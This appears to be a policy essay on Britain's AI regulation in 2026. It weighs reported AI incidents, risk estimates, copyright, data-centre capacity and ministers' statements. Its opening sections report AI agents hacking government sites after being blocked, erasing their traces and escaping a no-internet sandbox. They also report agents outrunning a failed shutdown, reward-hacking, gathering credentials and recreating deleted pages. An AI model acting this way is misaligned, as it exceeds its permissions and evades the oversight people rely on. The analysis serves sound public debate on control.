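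OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training, put its largest planned training run on hold and promised tighter isolation and monitoring. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers call the incident the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared, though Booth adds that the immediate consequences were limited.

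### Government websites

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was doing an ordinary research task about spending on medicines. When a website blocked its request for some information, the agent got into the system behind the site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Neither the company nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

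Sources disagree about the date of the breach. The AI Incident Database gives 18 June, and Forlini also places it in June, while ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July. OpenAI discovered the breach only in August and told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a department's general address. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data was "not particularly sensitive" and had not been "behind a particularly high fence". He was concerned that the agent had gained access without being asked to. The government closed the portal and opened an inquiry, which will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

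The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had, without the company's knowledge, meddled with sites belonging to the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI said its agents had accessed some data from US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

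The Canadian case is much weaker than the phrase "cyberattack on a government body" suggests. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that AI agents looking for divorce statistics had made crude attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada. *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that agents looking for school statistics also sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department site on 17 June, including one basic hacking attempt. None of these attempts appears to have succeeded. Transluce said it did "not confidently attribute" them to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents.

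OpenAI's general explanation is that its models were mostly doing routine research and often turn to government sites as authoritative sources. Asymmetric Security, a firm that analysed the agents' activity between March and September, agreed that the tasks seemed to have started innocently. But it found that agents had tried to erase traces of what they did, and it could not tell whether this was deliberate. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) adds that the agents refined their techniques in days, while human hackers usually take months or years.

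On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. This escape is in some ways more telling than the one in July, because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company then stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in three months. By then it had acknowledged dozens of other incidents. *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. The agent did little harm in that time, but two and a half hours is long for a system that works at a computer's speed.

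Some of the year's incidents had more to do with human carelessness than with AI. Willison (2026) describes a test by Irregular, an outside company, in which someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, so the model attacked the real one, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Agents also used more than ten other websites to pass messages, which The Express Tribune (2026) describes as closer to spam than to hacking. Counting every "rogue AI" headline would therefore overestimate how often models went beyond what they were told to do.

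### Which steps have happened

Some AI systems already behave in ways their makers don't want. OpenAI blames the July attack partly on reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. Training had rewarded some of this cheating, which made it more likely. Reward hacking is very different from a settled wish to harm people. Some agents, however, stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. People who worry about AI had predicted this behaviour, and it did not require the lust for power that Pinker finds implausible in a machine.

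Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical in their written reasoning and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after a second agent posted "GO" with a deadline. The refusals may be a sign that safety training partly works, but they did not stop the other 700, and a safeguard that works on most copies of a model may be inadequate when thousands are running.

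Agents that were not given internet access obtained it anyway, so opportunity was easier to get than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI points out that the July test ran without many of the protections its customers' models have. With the public ChatGPT's instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure in this test could be more than 100 times lower. This is the best reassuring evidence, but it comes from OpenAI itself, and the most capable models will always spend some time in testing before those protections are in place.

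The step with the most evidence is people's failure to notice. Weeks passed between the first warning in May and the alert in July, and if the June date is right, OpenAI learned of the Australian breach about two months after it happened. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the July activity more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The failure to stop the agents was temporary every time, because staff shut them down once they understood what was happening. There is no public case of an agent that kept running for long against a determined effort to remove it. The closest case is minor. SiliconANGLE reported that when a moderator of a German wiki deleted messages that agents had left there, the agents created backup pages.

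Nothing in 2026 came close to the last two steps. The known damage consists of stolen credentials, some private data, file names, health statistics that Australia later published, and private images from ChatGPT users. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that AI in the wrong hands was powerful enough to "cause a billion deaths". He was talking about misuse by people rather than loss of control, and a billion deaths, about one in eight people, would not be extinction.

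The incidents therefore show small versions of the middle steps, and how much we can infer from them about large versions is open to dispute. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalls that critics used to say AI would be dangerous only if it could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power and stop making things up. Companies then raised the billions by ordinary means. This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls the next step impossible. It doesn't show that every step will be easy, because people remember the obstacles that were overcome better than the ones that remain.

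### Capability and defence

The first step, AI that could overpower people, has not happened, but AISI's measurements show movement towards it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has figures for three fields:

- **Cyberattack.** Models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, compared with roughly one time in ten in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could finish unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.
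- **Biology.** People without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with a model's help as with the internet alone.
- **Autonomy.** On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

These figures are all a year old and understate what models can do now. The length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and would have nearly tripled by December 2026 if that trend had continued. Mythos has since completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. But each test also leaves out something difficult. Someone with a written plan for making a virus still has to do the laboratory work, and a program that copies itself in a simplified test may not survive on a network where people are looking for it.

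In the summer of 2026, AISI also reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during one of its own cybersecurity tests. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. According to Scientific American, the institute saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", and the severity went beyond anything it had anticipated. The surprise matters for Narayan's case because he relies on AISI to spot danger early.

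People can also use these abilities to commit crimes. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its July agents soon. It warns that attackers using these models may work faster, on a larger scale and with better coordination than attackers without them.

That supports Narayan's preference for stronger defences. But defences against known flaws may not protect against a system that finds unknown ones, and OpenAI's agents had already found several such flaws in July.

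### Why the estimates are so far apart

Hubinger puts the risk above 10 per cent, Scholz thinks a catastrophe is the most likely outcome, and Narayan calls it "pretty low-probability". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They answered in 2023, before any of the incidents above, so the figure is a baseline rather than a measure of opinion in late 2026.

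Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Carlsmith's 5 per cent was for humanity permanently losing power by 2070, whereas Coxon's warning was about everyone dying by 2030. Someone could believe that AI will probably take power from humanity eventually and still think extinction this decade is very unlikely.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) had people worried about AI debate sceptics with good forecasting records for eight weeks. The two groups' estimates hardly moved. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at about 40 and 30 per cent respectively, so a large part of their disagreement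 was about how quickly the world would change. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has, and put the burden of proof on anyone who predicted otherwise. The worried group thought that machines more capable than people would be so unlike earlier inventions that the past was a poor guide.

Both starting points are reasonable, and there is no record of earlier superintelligences to decide between them. People who think AI may kill everyone are also more likely to work on AI safety, so high estimates are more common among those who study the problem most closely. A survey of safety researchers is therefore a poor measure of the danger, though their estimates may still be right. Staff at AI companies have an incentive to play down the danger, because their shares are worth more if governments leave the companies alone.

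### What would change minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events that would shift the two groups' views. The most useful near-term indicator they found was whether an organisation like METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The July agents did acquire resources, namely other people's servers and credentials, but they did not set up a lasting copy of themselves beyond OpenAI's reach. If an agent did that, and kept running for weeks while its makers and the authorities tried to remove it, Narayan would have to be much less confident in the fourth step.

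He should also worry more if models hid their aims from people over long periods, and not just from an automated grader, or if agents seriously damaged a hospital or power network that was already well defended. More escapes like the one on 20 September should worry him too, because each one after a round of repairs makes it harder to believe that the next round will be enough.

The campaigners should become less worried if models grew much more capable over several years while incidents became rarer and milder. They should also worry less if progress in AI stalled before models gained the abilities that the first step requires. A reliable way to check a model's aims before anyone gives it power would be better still, because it would remove Sobel's main premise, that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control.

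A year with few detected incidents would be weak evidence by itself, since it could also mean that agents had become better at hiding. To strengthen that evidence, outside testers could plant misbehaving agents in a company's systems without warning the staff who monitor those systems, then publish how many the staff caught and how quickly.

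## Whether Britain needs a new law on superintelligence

Narayan claimed at the Politico Pub that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. His reasons, according to Breese, were that Britain lacks the energy and data centres "to build superintelligence in this country", and that copyright makes it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" based on the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

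If Narayan were right that Britain's laws and electricity supply already rule out developing superintelligence, a ban like Sobel's would be redundant inside Britain and would cost the country almost nothing. Ministers told the Lords in January that Britain's resilience depended on staying competitive in AI, but that objection to a ban is hard to reconcile with Narayan's. In any case, neither the legal nor the electricity part of his claim is convincing.

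### What copyright law forbids

Training a language model means copying an enormous amount of text, and in Britain copying a protected work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. The nearest exception lets people who have lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research, so a company cannot use it to build a product. Researchers must normally acknowledge the source, and they may not pass the copy on without permission or use it for anything else. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (2025) points out that British law also has no equivalent of the American fair-use defence.

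A company that copied most of the internet onto servers in Britain to train a commercial model would probably be infringing copyright, but developers may train on material that they own or have licensed. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law", and took the minister to mean that licensing enough text is difficult and expensive. Getty Images, a picture agency, already sells an image generator that it trained entirely on licensed pictures. Doing the same for a frontier language model would cost far more, but the law does not ban a company from training one if it pays for the licences.

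Copyright law's penalties are also wrong for this purpose. Buyers thought that training on unlicensed material was unlikely to be a crime, and copyright owners usually enforce their rights by suing. A court can award them damages or order a company to stop copying. Such an order might in principle end a training run, but only if an owner discovers the copying, proves it, and prefers a court order to a settlement. A company that paid to license its training material could build a superintelligence without infringing copyright.

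Developers can also improve a model without copying anyone's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. The developer can write the tasks or generate them by computer. A British laboratory could download an open Chinese model and train it further this way.

The government has considered relaxing the law on which Narayan relied. Its preferred option, in a consultation that opened in December 2024, was to let AI companies train on any work whose owner had not opted out. If copyright were Britain's ban on superintelligence, this change would have lifted most of it, yet ministers proposed it without mentioning safety. Musicians, authors and publishers objected fiercely. On 18 March, the government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Parliament had required. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright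 and Artificial Intelligence published*, wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" and would wait to see what happened in the courts, the economy and other countries.

### What the Getty case decided

British courts have come closest to ruling on AI training in Getty's case against Stability AI, a company incorporated in England. Getty claimed that Stability had copied millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a judgment of 4 November, records that Getty dropped this claim shortly before closing arguments because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty also dropped a claim about the pictures the model produced, because Stability had blocked the relevant prompts.

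Getty still had an argument about importing. British law forbids a business to import or distribute an "infringing copy" of a work if it knows or should know that the copy infringes. An article from abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion does not store any of Getty's pictures, but argued that the model was an infringing copy because producing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would have been unlawful in Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. As Sidley explains, she held that an article does not become an infringing copy merely because somebody used infringing copies to make it, and that Stable Diffusion had never contained an infringing copy.

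Getty did win a limited finding of trade mark infringement, over copies of its watermark in some of the images. The court did not rule on whether training a model in Britain on other people's work is lawful. In a further High Court ruling on 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge dismissed the training claim but ordered the record to state that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody would think the court had decided the question. She also let Getty appeal on the importing point, which she called "both novel and important" and which no court had considered before.

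Getty's appeal went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. As the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests, the ruling will leave gaps, because the judges cannot settle a claim about training that Getty no longer makes. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, thought Stability might win again on a different ground, because the Court of Appeal could reverse the High Court's finding that something intangible, like a model, can be an "article".

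Under the High Court's ruling, copyright does little to keep foreign models out. According to Hogan Lovells, the court held that Stability was not liable when people in Britain downloaded Stable Diffusion from sites abroad. *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (Gringras and Righini, 2025) concluded that companies that train abroad "face little legal threat" in Britain. A Getty victory on appeal could change this for models that people download, though perhaps not for services like ChatGPT, where the model stays on the company's servers. But such a ruling would apply equally to ordinary image generators and superintelligence, and a minister who wants Britain to lead the world in using AI would be unlikely to welcome that.

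### Whether Britain has the power

Narayan told the Politico Pub that Britain had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Breese found that his old department had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and that the forecast for 2030 is between 3.3 and 6.3. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

The developers of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, aimed to complete a campus of about 1.2 gigawatts in 2026. That one campus would equal three-quarters of Britain's data-centre capacity in 2024, which was spread over many buildings that already serve banks, shops and government departments. On these figures, the minister is right that Britain could not currently host one of the largest training sites.

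Britain might have enough capacity for a data centre like Abilene by 2030. The forecast implies an extra 1.7 to 4.7 gigawatts, enough on paper for one to three such sites, though most of it will go to other customers. Smaller sites matter too. Narayan told MPs in July that one of the first things he did as minister was to negotiate for 100,000 advanced AI chips, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). At roughly two kilowatts each with cooling, they would need about 200 megawatts. xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with the same number of chips, of an older type, to train its Grok models. If Britain put all of its new chips in one place, it would have a site that could have competed at the frontier in 2024.

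Nobody knows how much power a superintelligence would need, and Breese found no agreement even on how much computing it would take. Today's methods use more power with each generation, but a better method could reverse that, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

A company also need not be near the data centre where its model trains. Google DeepMind's researchers in London can work on a model that trains in the United States. The shortage of British data centres has not stopped them, and British copyright law would apply only to copying that happened in Britain. Sobel's draft would cover such a project, since it exempts only work that takes place wholly abroad. This is probably the biggest practical difference between his ban and the one Narayan says already exists.

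Narayan also cannot count the shortage of data centres as a safeguard while the government is helping companies to build them. He said at the Politico Pub that he would like Britain to reach a single-digit number of gigawatts by 2030, for "a minimal level of sovereign capability". In July he had called the AI growth zones, where data centres get faster planning permission, "foundational" to his strategy, and said they had drawn more than £28 billion of private investment.

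The minister could reply that the new data centres are for running AI in hospitals and factories. He told the committee that the government was not trying to spend large sums of public money on a frontier language model, and preferred fields like drug discovery, mathematics and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings behave. But private investors are paying for the data centres, and their customers will decide what to run there. World models are also not language models, so the ban he described at the Politico Pub might not cover some of the research he most wants.

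### What other laws could reach

Buyers told Breese that Britain has "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". Several general laws could still apply to them.

| Law | What it could do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for particular sectors, such as medical devices and finance | Keep an unsafe AI product out of a hospital or bank | Building the model, and uses outside those sectors |
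| Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Punish people who knowingly break into computers, including with AI | Break-ins by an agent that nobody told to do it |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Let ministers block the sale of a sensitive AI company | A company that builds a dangerous model itself |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Give ministers sweeping temporary powers in an emergency | Anything before an emergency has begun or is about to |

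The Civil Contingencies Act is the most powerful of these. Ministers could probably use it to order a data centre to shut down. But emergency regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make them again, and ministers can make them only once an emergency has begun or is imminent. By then it may be too late to stop a system that hides what it is doing, and the order would be no use if the system were running abroad, in Texas for example.

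These laws also leave doubt about who is responsible when an agent does harm. Suppose a charity in Leeds asks an agent to collect statistics on hospital waiting times, and the agent breaks into an NHS server to get them, much as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. The agent cannot be guilty of anything, because it is not a person in law. James Arnott of Pinsent Masons told Breese that in both Britain and Australia agents "appear incapable of being held liable" for fraud, for example. The charity made an innocent request, and the developer would be hard to convict of hacking because it did not intend a break-in.

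The NHS could still sue the developer for negligence. It would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss. A break-in that exposes some file names causes very little loss, so the claim would be worth little, even though near misses like this are what regulators most need companies to take seriously. A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Liability therefore works best for harms that are worth suing over but that somebody can still afford to pay for.

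Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that responsibility has to rest with the developers and deployers of agents, since they are "the only actors that could have changed the outcome". That seems right, but it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when one company builds a model and another connects it to the internet. OpenAI did both in Australia, but when two companies are involved, each can blame the other. Parliament could save the courts years of argument by deciding what each is responsible for.

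### The bill Labour promised

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out plans for new laws, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not list an AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would follow in 2025. It would turn the companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute independent of government.

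The government did not introduce a bill in 2025. By June, ministers had delayed it by at least a year and wanted it to cover copyright as well. In the autumn, insiders expected a 2026 bill covering only the most extreme risks. In December, a supporter of ControlAI's campaign complained in LabourList that the issue had not moved as quickly as it needed to "because of competing priorities". The supporter urged the government to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and set up a system to monitor development. Seven weeks later, a peer suggested a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament's record, the minister replied that AISI's approach was "bearing great fruit". There was still no bill when Narayan complained about doomerism, 27 months after the election, though he promised later in October to legislate where necessary.

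Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 probably contributed to the delay, because it gave ministers a reason not to regulate American companies. Including copyright in the same bill may have contributed too, because it tied a fairly popular plan for testing dangerous models to a bitter dispute with the creative industries. It is odd that Narayan then gave copyright law as a reason why no bill was needed.

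### Legislating now or waiting

The best argument for waiting is that Parliament does not yet know how to define what it wants to forbid, and a badly drafted offence could stop useful work without stopping dangerous work. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects to the American bill because, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. Sobel's draft has a similar problem, because current models already have some of its precursor skills.

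This is a good objection to a ban, but not to every AI law. A duty to report serious incidents or a power to test models before release would not need a definition of superintelligence. Both could apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The European Union's AI Act sets such a threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2025 California law sets one at 10^26. The number is somewhat arbitrary and goes out of date quickly, but a regulator can update it.

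*UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) also reported the argument about competitiveness that ministers made in the Lords. That argument is a case for investment, and a country can invest in AI while also regulating it.

Access to models is a more serious worry. Narayan fears that compulsion would spoil the arrangement by which American companies let AISI test their models early. The Carnegie Endowment warned in July that it was unclear "whether and on what terms" Britain would have the most advanced AI at all. But access is not secure under the voluntary arrangement either. At the July hearing Liam Byrne said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks, and no British law had provoked the delay. A company might respond to a British testing law by releasing its models later in Britain,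 which would be a real drawback. It seems less likely to abandon the market over a duty to report break-ins, since it already faces such a duty in California.

Waiting is also risky, because British laws take a long time to work. The government published its plans for online safety in April 2019, and the first main duties on companies took effect in March 2025, almost six years later. AISI found that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, task length would increase about 470-fold over the same period. The trend may well not last that long, but a government that waits for clear proof of danger before drafting a law is likely to be very late.

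For these reasons the case for a modest law looks strong. Reporting, testing powers and clear liability would be useful even if Narayan is right that extinction is very unlikely, because they deal with the sort of incident that has already happened. If Britain had been in Australia's place, the government would have learned of the break-in weeks sooner under a reporting duty with a short deadline. But Britain could compel a foreign company only if it did business in the country, and a fine would not recall an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

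The case for a ban is weaker for now, mainly because a ban would stop little that anyone is about to do in Britain. Its value would be in the treaty it might help bring about, and in restricting work done in London for projects that train their models abroad. The case will become stronger as the data centres open, and ministers could prepare for that without defining superintelligence. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs planning permission and a grid connection, so the government will know where every large training site in the country is, and it could make safety inspections a condition of approval.

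## How the government's language changed from October to December 2026

On 12 October, eleven days after the PoliticsHome story, Narayan gave a speech on AI safety at Imperial College London and sounded more alarmed than the headline had suggested. In the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he used the phrase "as we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence". Two weeks earlier he had told the Politico Pub that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence. He may have been using the word loosely for very capable AI, or talking about the world as a whole. Even so, it was striking for a minister to speak as if superintelligence were about to arrive. In 2023 Sunak had mentioned it only as part of an extreme and unlikely case.

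Narayan began with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills and factories, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called this a modest beginning, too small for the problem, but took from it the lesson that a government must look after the people who lose out when a new technology makes others more powerful. He said it needs institutions "with deep expertise to act" as well as new laws to do that. The obvious modern counterpart is AISI, which he praised for bringing together more than a hundred technical experts.

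Narayan is right that a law without inspectors does little good, but the history also supports giving inspectors legal powers. The inspectors he admired got theirs from an 1833 Act of Parliament, which also limited children's working hours, and they could enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI sees a company's models because the company agrees to show them, which was Maynard's complaint in July.

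He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to use every power the government had, though he added that it would not look to law alone. The promise to legislate is compatible with his remark about not doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill", though it sounds like a retreat, because a minister who thinks no new law is necessary can say both. The promise commits the government to very little until somebody says what would make a law necessary.

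Narayan also said that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees, and was right to expect the government to take such warnings extremely seriously. But he began his account of this responsibility with "new social harms", citing the ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a social media ban for under-16s. Neither measure would reassure people frightened by Coxon. Narayan said he shared the anxiety about jobs and children's futures, and promised that working people would not be left to bear the cost of the change. He was more sympathetic to worried people than the word "doomerism" suggests, but much of his sympathy was for worries other than extinction.

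### Standards and the G20

Narayan said that Britain could not be "an isolated island" because increasingly capable models were available for anyone to download. He therefore put much of his hope in the G20 presidency. He said AISI would help shape a shared understanding of technical standards and would publish an initial view that afternoon of the areas where it most wanted progress.

Technical standards matter because test results depend on the method. AISI's figure for how often models pass simplified tests of self-copying, for example, depends on which tests it chose and how much help it gave the models. Another country's institute could test the same model differently and get a reassuring answer. If governments agreed on a method, they could compare results, and a company could not pick whichever tester was easiest to satisfy. It is also easier to agree on how to measure a danger than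 on how much of it to accept, so standards are a sensible place to start, though governments would still have to decide what to do about a model that failed.

The work was still at an early stage seven weeks later. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that, before the next G20 meeting in Miami, AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion.

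The MP Liam Byrne had written to Narayan in September about holding a hearing on trust and AI security once Parliament returned. In a reply dated 23 September, eight days before PoliticsHome reported Narayan's complaint, he welcomed the idea, said that the risks of advanced AI deserved "serious scrutiny and informed public debate", and looked forward to meeting the committee in October. He could consistently want both more debate and less gloom, but the committee opened its inquiry with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were likely to say alarming things.

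### Burnham's "tipping point"

Burnham's language had been fairly balanced in September. When Hubinger backed Coxon's warning, Burnham acknowledged the "risks" of AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, went further and called for a new multinational treaty to regulate AI development. Burnham then told the United Nations that the leading companies were a "multiplier of risk". According to Breese, Burnham promised at the Labour conference to put AI "centre stage" during the G20 presidency and follow it with a "new global code" that would capture AI's benefits while being "clear-eyed about its risks".

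On 30 November he was much gloomier when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs, mainly Commons select committee chairs, that questions the prime minister several times a year. In his prepared statement he said that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He went slightly further when he spoke to the MPs. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him as saying "We're at the tipping point", and that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Coxon had given almost the same reason for resigning in September.

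Two days earlier, Burnham had asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what their own research showed and how worried they were about the pace of progress. He planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI in the coming days. The company heads have an interest in how governments see their products, so a warning from them alone would have been easy to dismiss as advertising or an attempt to influence the rules.

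The warning that he passed on to MPs came from his own officials. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors, had sent him the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November. Burnham asked for it to be made public the next day. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes several passages, which contain four main points:

1. AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development.
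2. On the present course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.
3. There is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.
4. Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may become available only once the acceleration is under way.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they believed the second point "though remain highly uncertain". They described the harm as "potentially significant", which is much weaker than a claim of extinction. The third point is about missing evidence, so it does not show that the techniques will fail. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current methods.

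The fourth point most weakens the policy Narayan had defended since the summer, which was to keep the present arrangements and change them if they stopped protecting the public. That policy depends on a warning that comes in time to act on. De Zoete and Burnikell thought there might not be one, and British laws take years to come into force. Their point also makes a lack of evidence compatible with almost any level of danger, and a government cannot respond to every threat that might become visible too late. But AISI was talking about a particular process that the companies themselves describe, and a modest precaution, such as requiring companies to tell the government how much of their AI research they have automated, would be reasonable even if the process turned out to be slow.

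Burnham also told the committee that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, had been "enabled using AI tools". The attack had forced the government to take some services offline the week before. Nobody had yet established who was responsible, and his office was more cautious, saying that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI. The attack made his warning more vivid, but he feared a tipping point at which AI would no longer do what anybody asked. The attack is evidence of a different danger, which is that people will misuse AI tools that follow their instructions.

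### What he proposed

Burnham's main proposal was an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hoped the G20 would sign at its summit in November 2027. He wanted it to establish that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and he set out four "guardrails". Judging by the incidents of 2026, the world was far from meeting any of them.

| Guardrail | The position in 2026 |
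|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape of 20 September within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | OpenAI discovered the Australian breach in August and told Australia on 10 September |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | AISI has early access to the leading American models only because the companies allow it |
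| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors" | Anyone can download very capable open models |

Reporting and independent checks are practical, and a government could require both of any company that does business in its country. The first guardrail, that humans must always retain control, is harder because nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. If control is a requirement, and there is no reliable evidence that present methods will keep much more capable systems under control, it seems to follow that companies should not build such systems until that evidence exists. This is close to what Geoffrey Irving thinks and to what Sobel wants. Burnham did not draw that conclusion in public. He asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help evaluating their models.

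The parliamentarians who wrote to him in September had asked for a British ban on superintelligence and an international agreement sought through the G20. He was now pursuing an agreement, but to keep AI under control rather than to prohibit superintelligence. His principle would allow a superintelligence that people could reliably control, which Sobel's bill would ban.

The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, which a coalition of willing countries probably would not. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The compact would therefore depend on each member passing its own rules, and Britain would need legislation roughly like what Labour promised in 2024. The timetable is also slow. In May AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months. At that rate, the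 tasks would be about five times as long by the time leaders met in November 2027.

At home, Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Narayan's seat at cabinet had been the main sign of how seriously the government took the subject, and a committee under the prime minister has more power than a single minister to settle disputes between departments. The Budget had also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. It is unclear from the announcement how much of this AISI would get for testing. Defences probably cost more than testing, and they would help against criminals even if no one ever loses control of an AI system.

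The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was the only legislation in the package. It would set tougher security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, bring data centres and IT providers under those rules, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The duty to report would fall on the organisation attacked, so an AI company whose agent broke into a hospital's computers would not obviously have to tell anyone, although it might be the first to know. The bill also left out government services. Ministers offered an amendment that would commit them to reviewing whether to include these services, so even after the attack on the DWP, the department was not certain to be covered.

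Before Burnham spoke, Trump had already made the objection that was hardest to answer, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His tone softened a little in November, when Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any form of robust regulation, according to Bloomberg. Britain does have expertise to offer, since AISI's American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. Burnham said he was opening that expertise to other countries, which might persuade governments with no testing body of their own but gives him little leverage over the United States, whose companies matter most.

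### "Incredibly worried"

Narayan was asked about this within two days. On 2 December Lynch reported for the Press Association that the minister had "suggested" he was worried about the possibility that AI could lead to human extinction, and compared the comment with what Burnham had told MPs. Reporters often use "suggested" when a politician accepts an interviewer's description rather than offering one.

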